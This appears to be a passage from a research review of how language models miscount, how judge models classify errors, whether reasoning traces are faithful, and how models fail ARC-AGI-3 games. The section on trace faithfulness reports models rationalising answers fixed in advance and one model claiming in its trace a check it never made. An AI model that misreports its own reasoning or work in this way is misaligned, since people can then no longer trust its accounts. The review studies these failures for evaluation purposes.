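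Reasoning usually didn't help. In 77 comparisons of the same model with reasoning on and off, the median change in counting capacity was zero, although reasoning typically used 224 times as many tokens. Dai and Fan explain that a model can write "37" in its reasoning but can't then find the 37th *a*. It could number the items while copying out the whole sequence, but the two models they tested on copying were exact only up to a few hundred items. By contrast, three models could follow chains of steps several times longer than their counting capacity when each step produced a value they could write down and find again.

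When there are more items than a model can count reliably, it commonly makes two kinds of error. Some answers miss the true count by a fixed amount, often one to five items but also about 50 or 100. Other answers are the same round number for a range of input lengths.

Gemini 3.7 Flash's answer was exactly 100 too low in 32 of its 47 errors beyond its limit, and the last digit was usually right. Dai and Fan asked for the answer in words to check whether the model dropped the hundred while writing the numeral. The answer was still exactly 100 too low in 31 of 62 errors, so the model must have dropped the hundred earlier, possibly in its reasoning.

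Dai and Fan suggest that counting hundreds of identical letters tests an ability that long tasks also require, keeping track of something that changes at every step. Among 24 models, those with higher counting capacity also tended to complete longer tasks, as measured by the evaluation group METR, even after controlling for general capability. Dai and Fan found this correlation by screening 66 benchmarks, and they haven't shown that better counting makes a model better at long tasks.

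### Which errors do models make on short lists?

Ait Hou and colleagues tested seven open models on lists of 3 to 15 items separated by spaces. They used five kinds of list: common English words, rare English words, nouns from one other language, nouns from several languages mixed together, and random strings of letters and digits. Every model answered the same 1,300 questions, covering 20 lists of each kind at each length.

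All seven models counted the random strings more accurately than the common words, even though the random strings used about four times as many tokens per item. This suggests that the errors here don't come mainly from words being split into several tokens, which is a common explanation for miscounting. The random strings may have been easier to count because they are easier to tell apart.

The models made different kinds of error. These are the results for common words:

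| Model | Correct | Share of errors that were too low | Main pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5-14B | 58% | 75% | Even numbers for odd lengths |
| Qwen 2.5-32B | 70% | 46% | Even numbers for odd lengths |
| Qwen 2.5-72B | 86% | 11% | A weaker preference for even numbers |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 45% | 92% | Even numbers for odd lengths |
| Gemma 2-27B | 38% | 94% | Even numbers for odd lengths |
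| OLMo 2-32B | 30% | 95% | A few mid-sized numbers |
| Llama 3.1-70B | 43% | 99% | Counts that are too low |

Qwen 2.5-32B correctly counted every list of 10 common words but only 5% of lists with 11, for which it tended to answer 12. With 15 words it was never right and often answered 14. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B also tended to answer with even numbers although it reasons before answering, so reasoning doesn't guarantee a careful count.

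Training a model to follow instructions seems to strengthen its preference for even numbers. Before this training, Qwen 2.5-32B was already 47 points more accurate on common-word lists of 10, 12 and 14 items than on lists of 11, 13 and 15, and afterwards the gap was 77 points. Ait Hou and colleagues could not identify what in training caused these patterns. Models from the same developer can also differ. Gemma 2-9B did not share the larger Gemma's preference for even numbers and gave the same mid-sized number for many of the longer lists.

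The spaces between the items may have made these lists harder. In Dai and Fan's test, Llama 3.3-70B counted 28 a's separated by commas but only 11 separated by spaces. The spaces may partly explain why the closely related Llama 3.1-70B failed on every list of 11 or more common words.

### Does the network contain the right count?

Researchers test whether a model has the right count internally by using a probe, a linear formula that predicts a list's length from the model's vectors. They fit the formula on many lists of known length. If it also works on new lists, the vectors contain information about the count. When the seven models answered wrongly, Ait Hou and colleagues' probes still recovered the true count 85% to 96% of the time. Probes trained on shuffled counts were right about 7% of the time.

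Garcia (2026), in *The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction*, offers an explanation for why a model can encode the right count but output the wrong one. A model's output layer has a direction for each token, and a token's score depends on how far the final vector points in that direction. A probe that predicts the count also has a direction, along which its prediction increases. In models with 0.4 to 14 billion parameters, Garcia's probes predicted the count almost perfectly, but their directions were nearly at right angles to those for digit tokens. The largest cosine was 0.032, or an angle of about 88 degrees. Moving a vector along the count direction would therefore barely change the digits' scores.

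The angle alone is weak evidence, because almost any two unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly at right angles. Garcia notes that the measured angles are no different from what chance would give. The experiments that retrain parts of the model are more informative. In the main task, Qwen3-8B had to count things of one kind mentioned in a passage:

| Version of the model | Correct when choosing only among digits | Correct in ordinary generation |
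|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 13.7% | 7.2% |
| Retrained digit directions | 60.7% | 0% |
| Retrained attention | 96.0% | 83.1% |

Retraining only the directions for the nine digits made the model much better at choosing among them, so the final vectors must have contained usable information about the count. This retraining did not help the model produce the right answer in ordinary generation, which required changes to attention. The 83.1% figure is an average over five training runs that mixed counting with other tasks, and three runs on counting alone reached 94.5% to 97.0%.

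After the attention training, the count direction in an early layer was still almost exactly perpendicular to the digit directions, yet the model usually counted correctly. So that angle can't be what prevents a correct answer, and the training must have improved how later layers use the count. It may also have taught the model how to answer this kind of prompt. In Garcia's tests, the unchanged model's accuracy ranged from 0.1% to 38.8% depending on the prompt format and how much the model could write.

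Venkatesh (2026), in *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, attributes similar errors to a late stage of processing. Given the word "apple" ten times, separated by spaces, Llama 3.2-1B answered 8, Llama 3.2-3B answered 14 and Qwen2.5-1.5B answered 8. Probes found the right count in the internal representations of all three. The wrong number became dominant 85% to 93% of the way through the network, in a feed-forward block, the part of a layer that processes each token's vector separately. Disabling the block changed the wrong answer, so the block helped cause it. Two larger Qwen2.5 models correctly answered 10.

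Ait Hou and colleagues tested whether weakening and reversing the output of a late feed-forward block would correct odd-length errors. Among errors not used to choose the block, this fixed 20% to 25% in two Qwen models but only about 5% in Gemma 2-27B, so two models can evidently make the same kind of error for different reasons. In Qwen 2.5-32B, the change corrected 84 answers but made 182 correct ones wrong.

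Probes can also overstate how much information a model has about the count. In a list of identical items, the count rises with the length of the prompt, so a probe might detect only the length. Dai and Fan ruled this out in six open models, with 20 to 120 billion parameters, by mixing other items into the lists. They could read the count and the length separately. But when they changed the vector at the last token along the probe's count direction, the models' answers almost never changed. Changing the count information at every item in the middle layers shifted the answers in three of the six models.

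The same experiments suggest that models miscount long sequences for a different reason than short lists. On short lists, the network often contains the right number but fails to use it. When the count exceeded a model's capacity, Dai and Fan found no layer with the exact count. In most of the models, the early layers still contained a rough measure of the count, and in the last layer the probe's estimate fell as the true count rose.

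Outside researchers can't repeat these experiments on Claude, GPT or Gemini, because the experiments require access to the models' internal vectors. The leading models probably don't make the same errors on short lists, since they can count far more than 15 identical items. However, they lose count as abruptly as open models do, which is consistent with a similar mechanism but doesn't establish one.

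### Do the errors lean low?

When language models miscount lists in text, some tend to answer too low and others too high. On common words, 99% of Llama 3.1-70B's errors were too low, compared with only 11% of Qwen 2.5-72B's. Of the three models that failed Venkatesh's test, two answered too low and one too high.

Even one model's errors can lean in different directions on different kinds of list. Averaging Ait Hou and colleagues' signed errors (the model's answer minus the true count) over all lengths gives these figures for Qwen 2.5-32B:

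| Kind of list | Correct | Average signed error |
|---|---|---|
| Common words | 70% | +0.02 |
| Rare words | 75% | +0.07 |
| One other language | 70% | −0.16 |
| Several languages mixed | 45% | −0.79 |
| Random strings | 92% | −0.07 |

On mixed-language lists of 15 items, the model's answers were 2.7 too low on average. On lists of common words, its overcounts and undercounts nearly cancelled out.

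A model that defaults to one number when it is uncertain can also appear to under-count. If that number is 11, its guesses will be too low on lists of 12 to 15 items and too high on lists of fewer than 11. Models are mostly uncertain about the longer lists, so most of these guesses will be too low. OLMo 2-32B may be an example, because its wrong answers were often 11, 8 or 9 and it got almost none of the longer lists of common words right.

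When the items are identical, models can fall back on numbers that are far too high. In the first version of Dai and Fan's study, Gemma 3-27B made its first error at 27 items and soon began answering 60. Claude Sonnet 4.6 often jumped to numbers such as 500, 1,000 or 2,000 after it lost count.

The evidence for under-counting is stronger when models have to find the items first. Overlooking an item can only lower a count, while losing track of a tally can raise or lower it. Malek and colleagues found that models may overlook some occurrences of a word in long paragraphs. The under-counting in *An Exam for Active Observers* may also come from models missing items in the pictures rather than losing count of those they found.

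*Do vision-language models search like humans?* (Wick, 2026) found no tendency to under-count small numbers of items. Two models had to count between one and four T's among L's, in pictures with 8, 16 or 32 letters. People who find one target in a picture often miss others, so a model that searched the same way should have counted too few. GPT-5.5 was right on 99.3% of the 300 pictures and Claude Opus 4.8 on 96.7%. Their answers rose by an average of 0.99 and 1.02 for each additional T, so neither model under-counted more as the number of T's increased.

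GPT-5.5 made only about two errors and Claude ten, so there is little evidence of whether they tend to overcount or undercount. People can usually recognise up to four things without counting, so the test may also have been too easy to reveal a bias that appears with larger numbers.

GPT-5.5 may have done well partly because it reasons longer about crowded pictures. When Wick asked whether a picture contained a T and there was none, GPT-5.5 used about 80 reasoning tokens on pictures with four letters and 422 on those with 32. Claude Opus 4.8 used three or four tokens regardless of the number of letters and was right every time. Pictures with 10 or 20 T's would show whether either model under-counts when there are more to find.

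## Can the classification of errors be trusted?

Many figures for reversals and omissions depend on someone reading a wrong answer and deciding what went wrong. Researchers usually collect a model's wrong answers, define categories, have a judge model give each answer one label, and compare each category's share of the errors across models. *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas* (2026) automates most of this. A language model describes each failure, groups the descriptions into categories, and applies the categories to all the failures. The researchers used this method on 83 models and 35 datasets.

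The share of errors in each category depends on the judge's instructions and on how errors that fit two categories are counted, as well as on the models themselves.

### When an error fits two categories

Suppose a model gives ten wrong answers to puzzles like the roster problem. In three, it leaves out a valid roster it never found. In two, it reaches the right count and then changes it. In the other five, it finds a valid roster and later strikes it out, which is both an omission and a reversal. If each answer can have only one label, the researchers need a rule for those five. One rule is to check the categories in a fixed order and use the first that fits.

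| Label | Omission tested first | Reversal tested first |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | 8 | 3 |
| Reversal | 2 | 7 |

Omission is the more common label in one order and reversal in the other, although the answers are the same. Suppose a second model makes six pure omissions and four pure reversals, so its omission share is 60% in either order. It appears to omit less often than the first model if omission comes first (60% against 80%), but twice as often if reversal comes first (60% against 30%).

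Beesetty (2026), in *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason*, found the same problem in real data. The study set out to measure "Compositional Collapse", in which a model notices a required part of a problem, such as a rate that changes partway through, and then drops or misapplies it. This resembles reversal, because the model abandons something it noticed, and omission, because the solution lacks a required part.

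Twelve models answered grade-school word problems in eleven languages and got 1,546 of 2,316 wrong. Claude Sonnet 5, the judge, looked separately for evidence of Collapse, broken formatting, and "Reasoning Drift", in which a solution starts correctly but a later error spreads through it. Each wrong answer then received the first label that fit, starting with Collapse.

Collapse was the most common label for every model. But 50.1% of the wrong answers had evidence for more than one category, nearly always Collapse and Drift. An answer that drops part of the problem halfway through can fit both, because the omission is also a later error that spreads. When Beesetty tested for Drift first, Drift became the most common label for eleven of the twelve models.

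Across the six possible orders of the three tests, Collapse's share of the failures ranged from 26.4% to 76.4%, and it was the largest category in only three of those orders. The higher figure counts every failure with evidence of Collapse, and the lower one counts only those with no evidence for another category.

The order also changes which models seem most prone to Collapse. Subtracting the answers with several labels from Beesetty's published shares gives these approximate figures:

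| Model | Collapse share, Collapse tested first | Collapse share, Drift tested first |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 62.5% | 52% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 66.1% | 36% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 50.0% | 11% |
| Neural-Chat-7B | 90.2% | 18% |

Claude Sonnet 5 goes from the second-lowest share of the twelve models to the highest. Of its errors, 10.9% had several labels, compared with 72.3% of Neural-Chat-7B's. Its errors may have been clearer, but it was also judging its own answers, which could explain the low figure. Beesetty could not separate the two explanations.

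Beesetty therefore withdrew the claim that Collapse was the dominant failure and instead reported the share of errors with any evidence of Collapse, which ranged from 50.0% to 90.2% across models. That share doesn't depend on the order of the tests, but it is accurate only if the judge's evidence is.

### Do people agree with the judge?

Two raters will agree on some answers by luck, so researchers often report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this:

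kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is what chance would give.

Beesetty asked native speakers of all eleven languages to review 179 answers without seeing the judge's verdicts. On whether the answer was correct, they agreed with the judge almost perfectly, with a kappa of 0.932. For the 142 answers they considered wrong, they also decided whether the model had noticed a key detail and then dropped or misused it:

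| | Reviewer found Collapse | Reviewer did not |
|---|---|---|
| Judge found Collapse | 38 | 56 |
| Judge did not | 14 | 34 |

The judge and the reviewers agreed on 72 of the 142 answers, or 50.7%. The judge found Collapse in 66.2% of the answers and the reviewers in 36.6%, so they would have agreed on 45.7% by chance. The kappa is therefore only 0.093.

Beesetty had a second native speaker of each language label the same 142 answers to find out whether the category was too vague for anyone to apply or the judge was applying it differently from people. The second reviewers marked 21 as unclear. On the other 121, agreement between the two rounds of reviewers was 0.659, while neither round's agreement with the judge was above 0.094. People could apply the category fairly consistently, so vagueness wasn't the main problem.

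The judge's instructions differed from the reviewers' in four ways. They counted parts of a problem that the model had "noticed or invented", while the reviewers' definition covered only parts it had noticed. The judge had to look for evidence of every kind of failure in every answer, which encourages it to find some, while the reviewers answered a single yes-or-no question. The judge's instructions also gave no example of Collapse and required it to grade against the reference answer.

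Beesetty then gave Claude Sonnet 5 the reviewers' instructions word for word. On the 106 answers that everyone had given a definite label, its agreement with the second round of reviewers rose from 0.147 to 0.636. Its new labels agreed with its own labels from the original instructions at only 0.197. Under the original instructions, two other judges, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen2.5-32B, had agreed with the reviewers no better than Claude Sonnet 5 had.

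This discredits the labels that one set of instructions produced, but not models' ability to classify errors, since the same model came close to human agreement with better instructions. The reviewers could also be wrong, because they all saw the same example and may have shared a narrow reading of it. The study covers one category and only eight underlying problem structures, all in grade-school mathematics.

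A judge can also mislabel many individual answers and still get the overall share right. If it wrongly adds ten cases of Collapse and misses ten others, the total doesn't change. Beesetty's sample was too small to test whether better labelling would change the ranking of models. Published shares of error types may therefore be roughly right, but they need to be checked against human labels, using the judge's actual instructions.

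Other studies that made such a check got mixed results. In *AlphaDiana* (2026), which uses 17 error codes for the work of AI agents, two people agreed on 86.8% of decisions about whether an error was present, but their kappa was only 0.472. Raw agreement can look high because most errors are absent from most answers. The judge model agreed with the two people about as well as they agreed with each other, with 88.0% raw agreement and a kappa of 0.538. People also agreed only weakly on the 13 error types in *CulturalRiddles* (2026), with a kappa of 0.41 or 0.31 depending on how partial credit was treated. *CulturalRiddles* therefore uses the types only for description.

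One of the six categories in *Silent Failures in Quantized LLM Reasoning* (Oladri, Varadaraju Priya and Wu, 2026) is directly relevant to reversals. It covers wrong answers in which the model reaches a correct intermediate answer and then continues unnecessarily. Two people labelled 300 outputs and agreed at 0.906 overall and perfectly on this category. But when two passes by judge models labelled another 600 outputs, they agreed on only one of the 13 cases in this category (7.7%). They agreed on none of the 36 cases where a single early error spread through the solution. These numbers are small, but they are a reason to be cautious about relying on a judge model to count reversals. In their study of compressed models, Lotfi and colleagues sensibly checked GPT-5's labels against human ones first.

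### A translation error that looked like a model failure

Overall, Beesetty's judge found Collapse 1.81 times as often as the first reviewers did. Much of the difference came from one round of the test, which contained only two problems, so the gap may not reflect a general bias in the judge.

In the English version of these problems, a man named Ibrahim has dogs that each have "13 puppies with spots", 702 puppies in all. The reference answer includes them among the spotted animals, for a total of 801 out of 900, or 89%. The Bengali and Chinese translations leave out "with spots". As written, they lead to 99 out of 900, or 11%, which is the answer in the Bengali transcripts. All twelve models scored zero on this round in both languages.

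Using 89% as the reference answer, the judge concluded that the models had noticed Ibrahim's puppies and then mishandled them. It recorded Collapse in 27 of the 32 Bengali and Chinese answers in the sample, while the two rounds of reviewers recorded it in 4 and 8. One reviewer noted, unprompted, that the question never mentioned spots.

Outside this round, the judge found Collapse only 1.17 times as often as the reviewers. The translation error doesn't explain the whole gap, because even in the round's 25 answers to correctly translated versions, the judge found Collapse in 76% and the reviewers in 28%. But 21 of those answers were in Telugu, which only Beesetty reviewed in the first round. Agreement on individual answers was also low outside the round, with a kappa of 0.180.

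A program that compares the numbers in each translation could not have found this error, because the translation kept the number 13. It did find a Chinese problem in which "eight vacant apartments in each of five complexes" had become "every apartment", which changes the answer from 40 to 500.

Beesetty recommends four checks before anyone compares types of failure across models. Researchers should run the tests in different orders and report how many errors fit more than one category, both of which take almost no effort. They should also have people label a sample that includes the hard cases. Beesetty's early results suggested no bias in the judge, which found Collapse in 62.1% of answers against the reviewers' 58.6%, but those results covered only the first six languages to come back, which were the ones the models did best in. Finally, if a judge and people disagree mostly in one direction,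 researchers should read the answers they disagree on before reporting a bias.

Two people need to classify the errors in each answer in the human sample, because with only one, Beesetty could not have told a vague category from a poorly instructed judge. *HOLogicBench* (2026), a test of logical reasoning, guards against some of the other problems. Its judge, GPT-6 Astra, can record several errors for one answer and separately marks cases where the question is ambiguous or the reference answer may be wrong.

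### Does a trace show why a model answered as it did?

Raters who agree on every label can still be wrong about the cause of an error, because they see only what the model wrote. A model's answer may already be fixed before it writes the reasoning that appears to lead to it.

*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) tested whether models reason after they have already decided by forcing an answer after each sentence. If the answer stops changing partway through the trace, the model probably wrote the rest after deciding. With the same method, Datta and colleagues found that Qwen3-4B changed its answer on only 32% of questions, and wrote about 760 more tokens after the last change. The 32% is an average that includes tool-selection tasks, where answers hardly ever change. The later text could also have been a check that might have changed the answer but didn't.

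Researchers can also look for the answer in a model's internal activity before it writes anything. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, trained probes to predict five small models' final answers from their activity just before the reasoning began. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, most probes scored above 0.9 on questions about anachronisms, social behaviour and sports. The probes for logical deduction, generally the task on which reasoning improved the models' accuracy most, scored between 0.69 and 0.88.

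To test whether this activity affects the answer, the researchers pushed the activity toward the opposite answer while the model wrote. This often changed the answer, and did so more often than equally strong pushes in unrelated directions. Sometimes the model invented a premise to fit the new answer, such as that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. Other times it gave sound reasons and then a conclusion that didn't follow from them. The push continued while the model wrote its final answer, so it may have partly changed that answer directly rather than through the reasoning. It also had little effect on the one reasoning model the researchers tried.

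*Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results for reasoning models deciding whether to call a software tool. A probe could sometimes predict the decision before the first reasoning token. Steering the model's internal activity changed its behaviour in 7% to 79% of examples, depending on the model and test, and the reasoning trace often contained a justification for the new choice.

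How early probes can read a model's answer seems to depend on the task. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared what probes could read from DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B with what another model could infer from the trace so far. On MMLU questions, which mostly test recall, the probes could predict the final answer long before it could be inferred from the trace. On the harder GPQA questions, DeepSeek-R1's internal answer and its written reasoning developed at almost the same rate. The difference between MMLU and GPQA was smaller for GPT-OSS.

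*Why2Speak* (2026) describes a model that chooses actions and can decline to act. Its decision appears very late in the reasoning. Three quarters of the way through, a probe still predicted the decision no better than the text alone did, scoring at most 0.68 on the same scale. At the end, the probe scored 0.976.

Another problem is that an answer decoded from a model's activity may be only the name it is about to write, rather than a decision it has made. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) gave Qwen3.5-4B puzzles in which it had to consider several candidates, and examined its activity just before it named a wrong one. A probe trained to predict the next candidate it would name was right 96.6% of the time. A probe trained to predict its final answer was right 22.1% of the time, against 18.6% by chance.

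This doesn't explain all early answers. On MMLU questions, Han and colleagues used a probe to predict Qwen3-8B's final answer well above chance before the trace had mentioned any option. The model, the task and the probe all differed between the two experiments, so we can't tell which difference mattered. Still, the evidence for early decisions is weaker on tasks that need several dependent steps, where the answer is most likely to depend on work in the trace.

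Models can also justify answers that come from an unstated preference. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, asked 15 models pairs of questions with opposite answers. In one pair, the first question was whether the Ajay River in India is south of Salar de Arizaro in Argentina, and the second was whether Salar de Arizaro is south of the Ajay River. Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly answered no to the first in 198 of 200 attempts, reasoning that India is in the northern hemisphere. But it wrongly answered no to the second in 126 of 200, in one case arguing that "south of" means little for places on different continents.

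Someone who read only one trace might take its argument for ordinary reasoning, but the two together suggest a preference for "no". Arcuschin and colleagues found such patterns in 13.5% of pairs for GPT-4o-mini and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking on. The wording might instead have changed which facts the models recalled, but for the typical model, only the argument changed, not the facts, in about a fifth of the inconsistent pairs. These models are now old, and newer ones may show such patterns more or less often.

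A model can also write in its trace that it made a check when it did not. On one university-level mathematics problem, Claude 3.7 Sonnet tried one example for *n* = 2, wrote that it had carefully examined the constraints, and concluded that no larger *n* had a solution. The conclusion was right, so a judge that looked for the first correct result could have credited the model with a derivation it did not have.

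The most useful evidence about reversals is that written doubt usually accompanies real uncertainty. Boppana and colleagues found that backtracking and reconsideration occurred almost exclusively in responses where the probes also showed a large shift in the model's expected answer. However, they found no consistent link between the step where the model wrote the doubt and the step where its answer shifted. So when DeepSeek-R1-32B changed 220 to 198, its doubt was probably genuine, but writing it down may not have caused the change.

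### Which of the three failures needs the least judgement to measure?

Researchers test for position bias by reordering the options and recording which one the model chooses, without reading its reasoning. A model can give plausible reasons for an option it chose because of its position, so anyone who relied on those reasons would attribute the error to a misread fact or a bad argument.

Identifying omissions takes some judgement about which members belong in the complete set. Reviewers can disagree about an acceptable synonym or an ambiguous rule, and a poor translation can make the reference set wrong, as it did for Ibrahim's puppies. Once the reference set is sound, a program can count each answer's missing and extra members, and an answer with both can count towards both totals. *HyperLogic* used a judge model's labels instead, so its ratios of omissions to over-inclusions would be more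 reliable if the researchers recalculated them from the solver's sets. Under-counts are simpler to identify, because the researchers only have to subtract the true number from the model's answer.

Classifying an error as a reversal requires the most judgement. A program can compare forced answers with the final one, as in *Thinking Past the Answer*, but researchers still have to decide whether the model had reached a conclusion or was only trying out a number.

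Explaining the loss takes more interpretation. Sorting negative flips by hand, Zhou, Ling and colleagues separated explicit rejections of a correct answer from mistakes made while trying another method. A second reader might draw that line elsewhere, since doubt about the first method often leads a model to try another. Experiments that insert a doubt into some traces and leave others unchanged avoid this problem, because the researchers know what they changed and only have to compare the final answers.

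## Does each model have its own pattern of errors?

Some researchers describe each model as having its own characteristic mix of errors, while others find that models share the same weaknesses. If each model has its own mix, the errors on a set of problems should differ more between two models than between two runs of the same model. Models with shared weaknesses should fail on the same problems, and give the same wrong answers, more often than chance would predict from their error rates.

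Models can share weak spots and still have different error profiles. Suppose two models fail the same 20 roster puzzles out of 100. The first omits a roster in 15 of them and abandons a correct list in five, while the second omits a roster in five and abandons a correct list in 15. Models can also have similar profiles without failing on the same puzzles. Six of the seven models in *HyperLogic* had similar shares of omissions, but that doesn't show that they left out the same cases.

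### Profiles built from sorted errors

*ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas* compares the error profiles of more models than any other study discussed here. Its judge, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, receives each wrong answer along with the reference answer, if there is one, and up to three correct answers from other models. The judge lists the steps a correct answer needs, checks the wrong answer against them, and writes a short label for the first major error. It then sorts these labels into categories.

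The researchers sampled about a tenth of each model's failures, about 7,000 in all, and grouped them into 17 categories. The largest, a missing required element, made up 15.6% of the failures. In one such failure, Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite had to find every solution of a³ + b³ + c³ = 2001 in positive whole numbers. It found all three orderings of 10, 10 and 1, but gave only one as its final answer. Counting errors made up 4.7% of the failures, but that category includes overcounts as well as undercounts. There is no category for reversals.

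Models that took the same tests differed in the kinds of errors they made. Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite left out required content most often and made the fewest formatting errors. Claude 3.5 Haiku tended to make logical errors, and Mixtral 8x22B tended to make computational ones. On MMLU-Pro, reasoning errors made up a larger share of GPT-4o's mistakes than of Gemini 1.5 Pro's, while Gemini 1.5 Pro made more factual errors.

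Gemini 1.5 Pro made fewer computation errors than the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash and left its reasoning incomplete less often. These are counts of errors, not shares of each model's total errors, so Pro's higher accuracy could explain some of the difference.

For each of five error categories on MMLU-Pro, the researchers tested the difference between the best and worst of three models. Four of the five differences were statistically significant. Picking the two extremes makes a significant result more likely, but with only three models it can't explain the p-values below 0.001 in three of the categories.

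A bigger problem is that the error labels are not stable. When the researchers reworded the judge's instructions and read 100 of the resulting comparisons by hand, the label had changed to a different error in a quarter of them. They also did not check whether a model's error profile stays the same when it answers the same questions again. The named models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the study is better evidence that profiles can differ between models than of how any current model fails.

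Other differences between models are matters of degree. *The ORCA Benchmark* (2025) tests five models on everyday calculations. Choosing the wrong method or formula accounted for 13.4% of all errors, but 17.8% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's.

### How two models failed at unfamiliar games

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of 135 small turn-based games that come without instructions. The player sees a grid of coloured squares and has to work out what each action does and how to win. The score depends on how many levels the player completes and how many actions it takes compared with people.

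*Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes how ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, looked for error profiles in 160 runs by the two models. The foundation wrote a winning strategy for each public game and had the coding agents Codex and Claude Code compare the models' reasoning with it. The agents then looked for patterns across games and between the two models, and a person checked the findings.

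Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 both often identified what an action did but not the rule behind it. They also mistook the games for familiar ones, such as Tetris, and completed levels without working out why they had won. But ARC Prize concluded that Opus 4.7 settled on wrong theories early and acted on them, while GPT-5.5 often stated the right theory without committing to it.

In the game cn04, Opus had correctly found by step 23 that it could rotate a piece and then place it. But it then tried to make whole shapes overlap, by step 60 was treating changes in the top row as a sign of progress, and scored zero. In ar25, where movements are mirrored, GPT-5.5 identified the mirror effect but then considered Tetris, Frogger, Pong and the Tower of Hanoi instead of building a plan around reflection.

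The examples separate the models less neatly than the conclusion suggests, because Opus, like GPT-5.5, also abandoned correct ideas. In cn04, it had the right idea before it pursued a wrong one. On the second level of ar25, it discovered at step 227 that it could move the mirror's axis, then drifted to rules it had invented.

The two models also gave their explanations under different conditions. GPT-5.5 did not return its reasoning in the standard test, so ARC Prize ran it in an "analysis mode" intended to make it describe more explicitly how it was interpreting the game and choosing its next move. A model that must keep explaining its interpretation may state more theories, which is the trait ARC Prize attributes to GPT-5.5. Running both models in both modes would show how much of the contrast comes from the mode.

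The 160 runs across 25 public games average about three per model per game. The article describes examples but does not report how often each model showed its supposed pattern.

### How quickly a portrait ages

GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 both scored under 1% in spring 2026, but their successors did far better within months:

| Model | Date | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | Spring 2026 | 0.2% | |
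| GPT-5.5 | Spring 2026 | 0.4% | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 7.8% | |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 79% | |

The adapted setup preserves the model's private reasoning between actions and condenses long histories. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that GPT-6.2 Astra achieved a perfect score with this setup. The November scores on the standard setup come from two 2026 articles by Zvi Mowshowitz, *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* and *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*.

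Some errors that seemed characteristic of a model may have come from the standard setup. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that this setup discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but the setup also dropped the oldest of these once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised long histories, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. The model completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first.

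A model that can't see its earlier reasoning might well reopen questions it had already settled, as GPT-5.5 did. But OpenAI ran this comparison on GPT-5.6 Sol, which wasn't one of the two models in the 160 runs, so it doesn't show how much the missing reasoning contributed to the difference between those two.

Another change of setup had an even larger effect. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues had models write each game's rules as a program and test it against the record of play. Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 together scored 99% on the public games, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95%. The researchers replayed low-scoring games with a second model or a higher reasoning setting and kept the better result, which raised both figures somewhat. Even so, whether a model fails to turn observations into rules evidently depends on what the setup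 has it do with them.

ARC Prize had described GPT-5.5 as failing to compress its observations into a theory, but by September that description no longer fitted OpenAI's newest model. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model compressed its observations unusually well, into a shorthand of its own with entries such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2". With the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the typical person on 96% of the levels.

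That analysis concentrates on how Astra succeeded, so it doesn't show what went wrong in the standard runs. The newest models still fail at other work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested both models and four others on tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none of the six met the group's standard for an employee.

### Do models choose the same wrong answers?

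When several models fail a multiple-choice question, they often pick the same wrong option. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models, and those that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. This agreement means more when many models fail the question, because a few random choices will often coincide.

Haj Ahmed and Grissom (2026), in *ADAGE*, asked 14 open models which of four proverbs fitted a short story. For each question, they calculated the share of wrong answers that went to the most popular wrong option. They compared the average with 33%, the share if wrong answers were spread evenly over the three wrong options.

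That benchmark is too low, because random choices are rarely spread evenly. If two models each pick one of three wrong options at random, they will agree a third of the time, for a share of 100%. Otherwise the share is 50%, so the average is 67%. The models' accuracies allow a rough estimate of what random choices would produce in each language:

| Language | Share on the most popular wrong option | Models wrong per question, of 14 | Expected from random choices |
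|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 65% | 6.4 | about 53% |
| Japanese | 62% | 4.4 | about 58% |
| Amharic | 53% | 9.8 | about 49% |

The last column is approximate because the number of wrong models varies between questions. Only the Arabic result is clearly above chance. The small excess in Amharic may come partly from position bias, because two of the larger models strongly favoured certain positions in that language.

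Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, shows how position bias can look like a shared weakness. Ali looked for groups of questions that 24 models tended to get right or wrong together, which might suggest that the questions need the same knowledge. Apart from differences in overall skill, the largest pattern came from a single model, Llama-3.2-1B, which preferred certain answer letters. When Ali rotated the options, the pattern followed the letter rather than the question.

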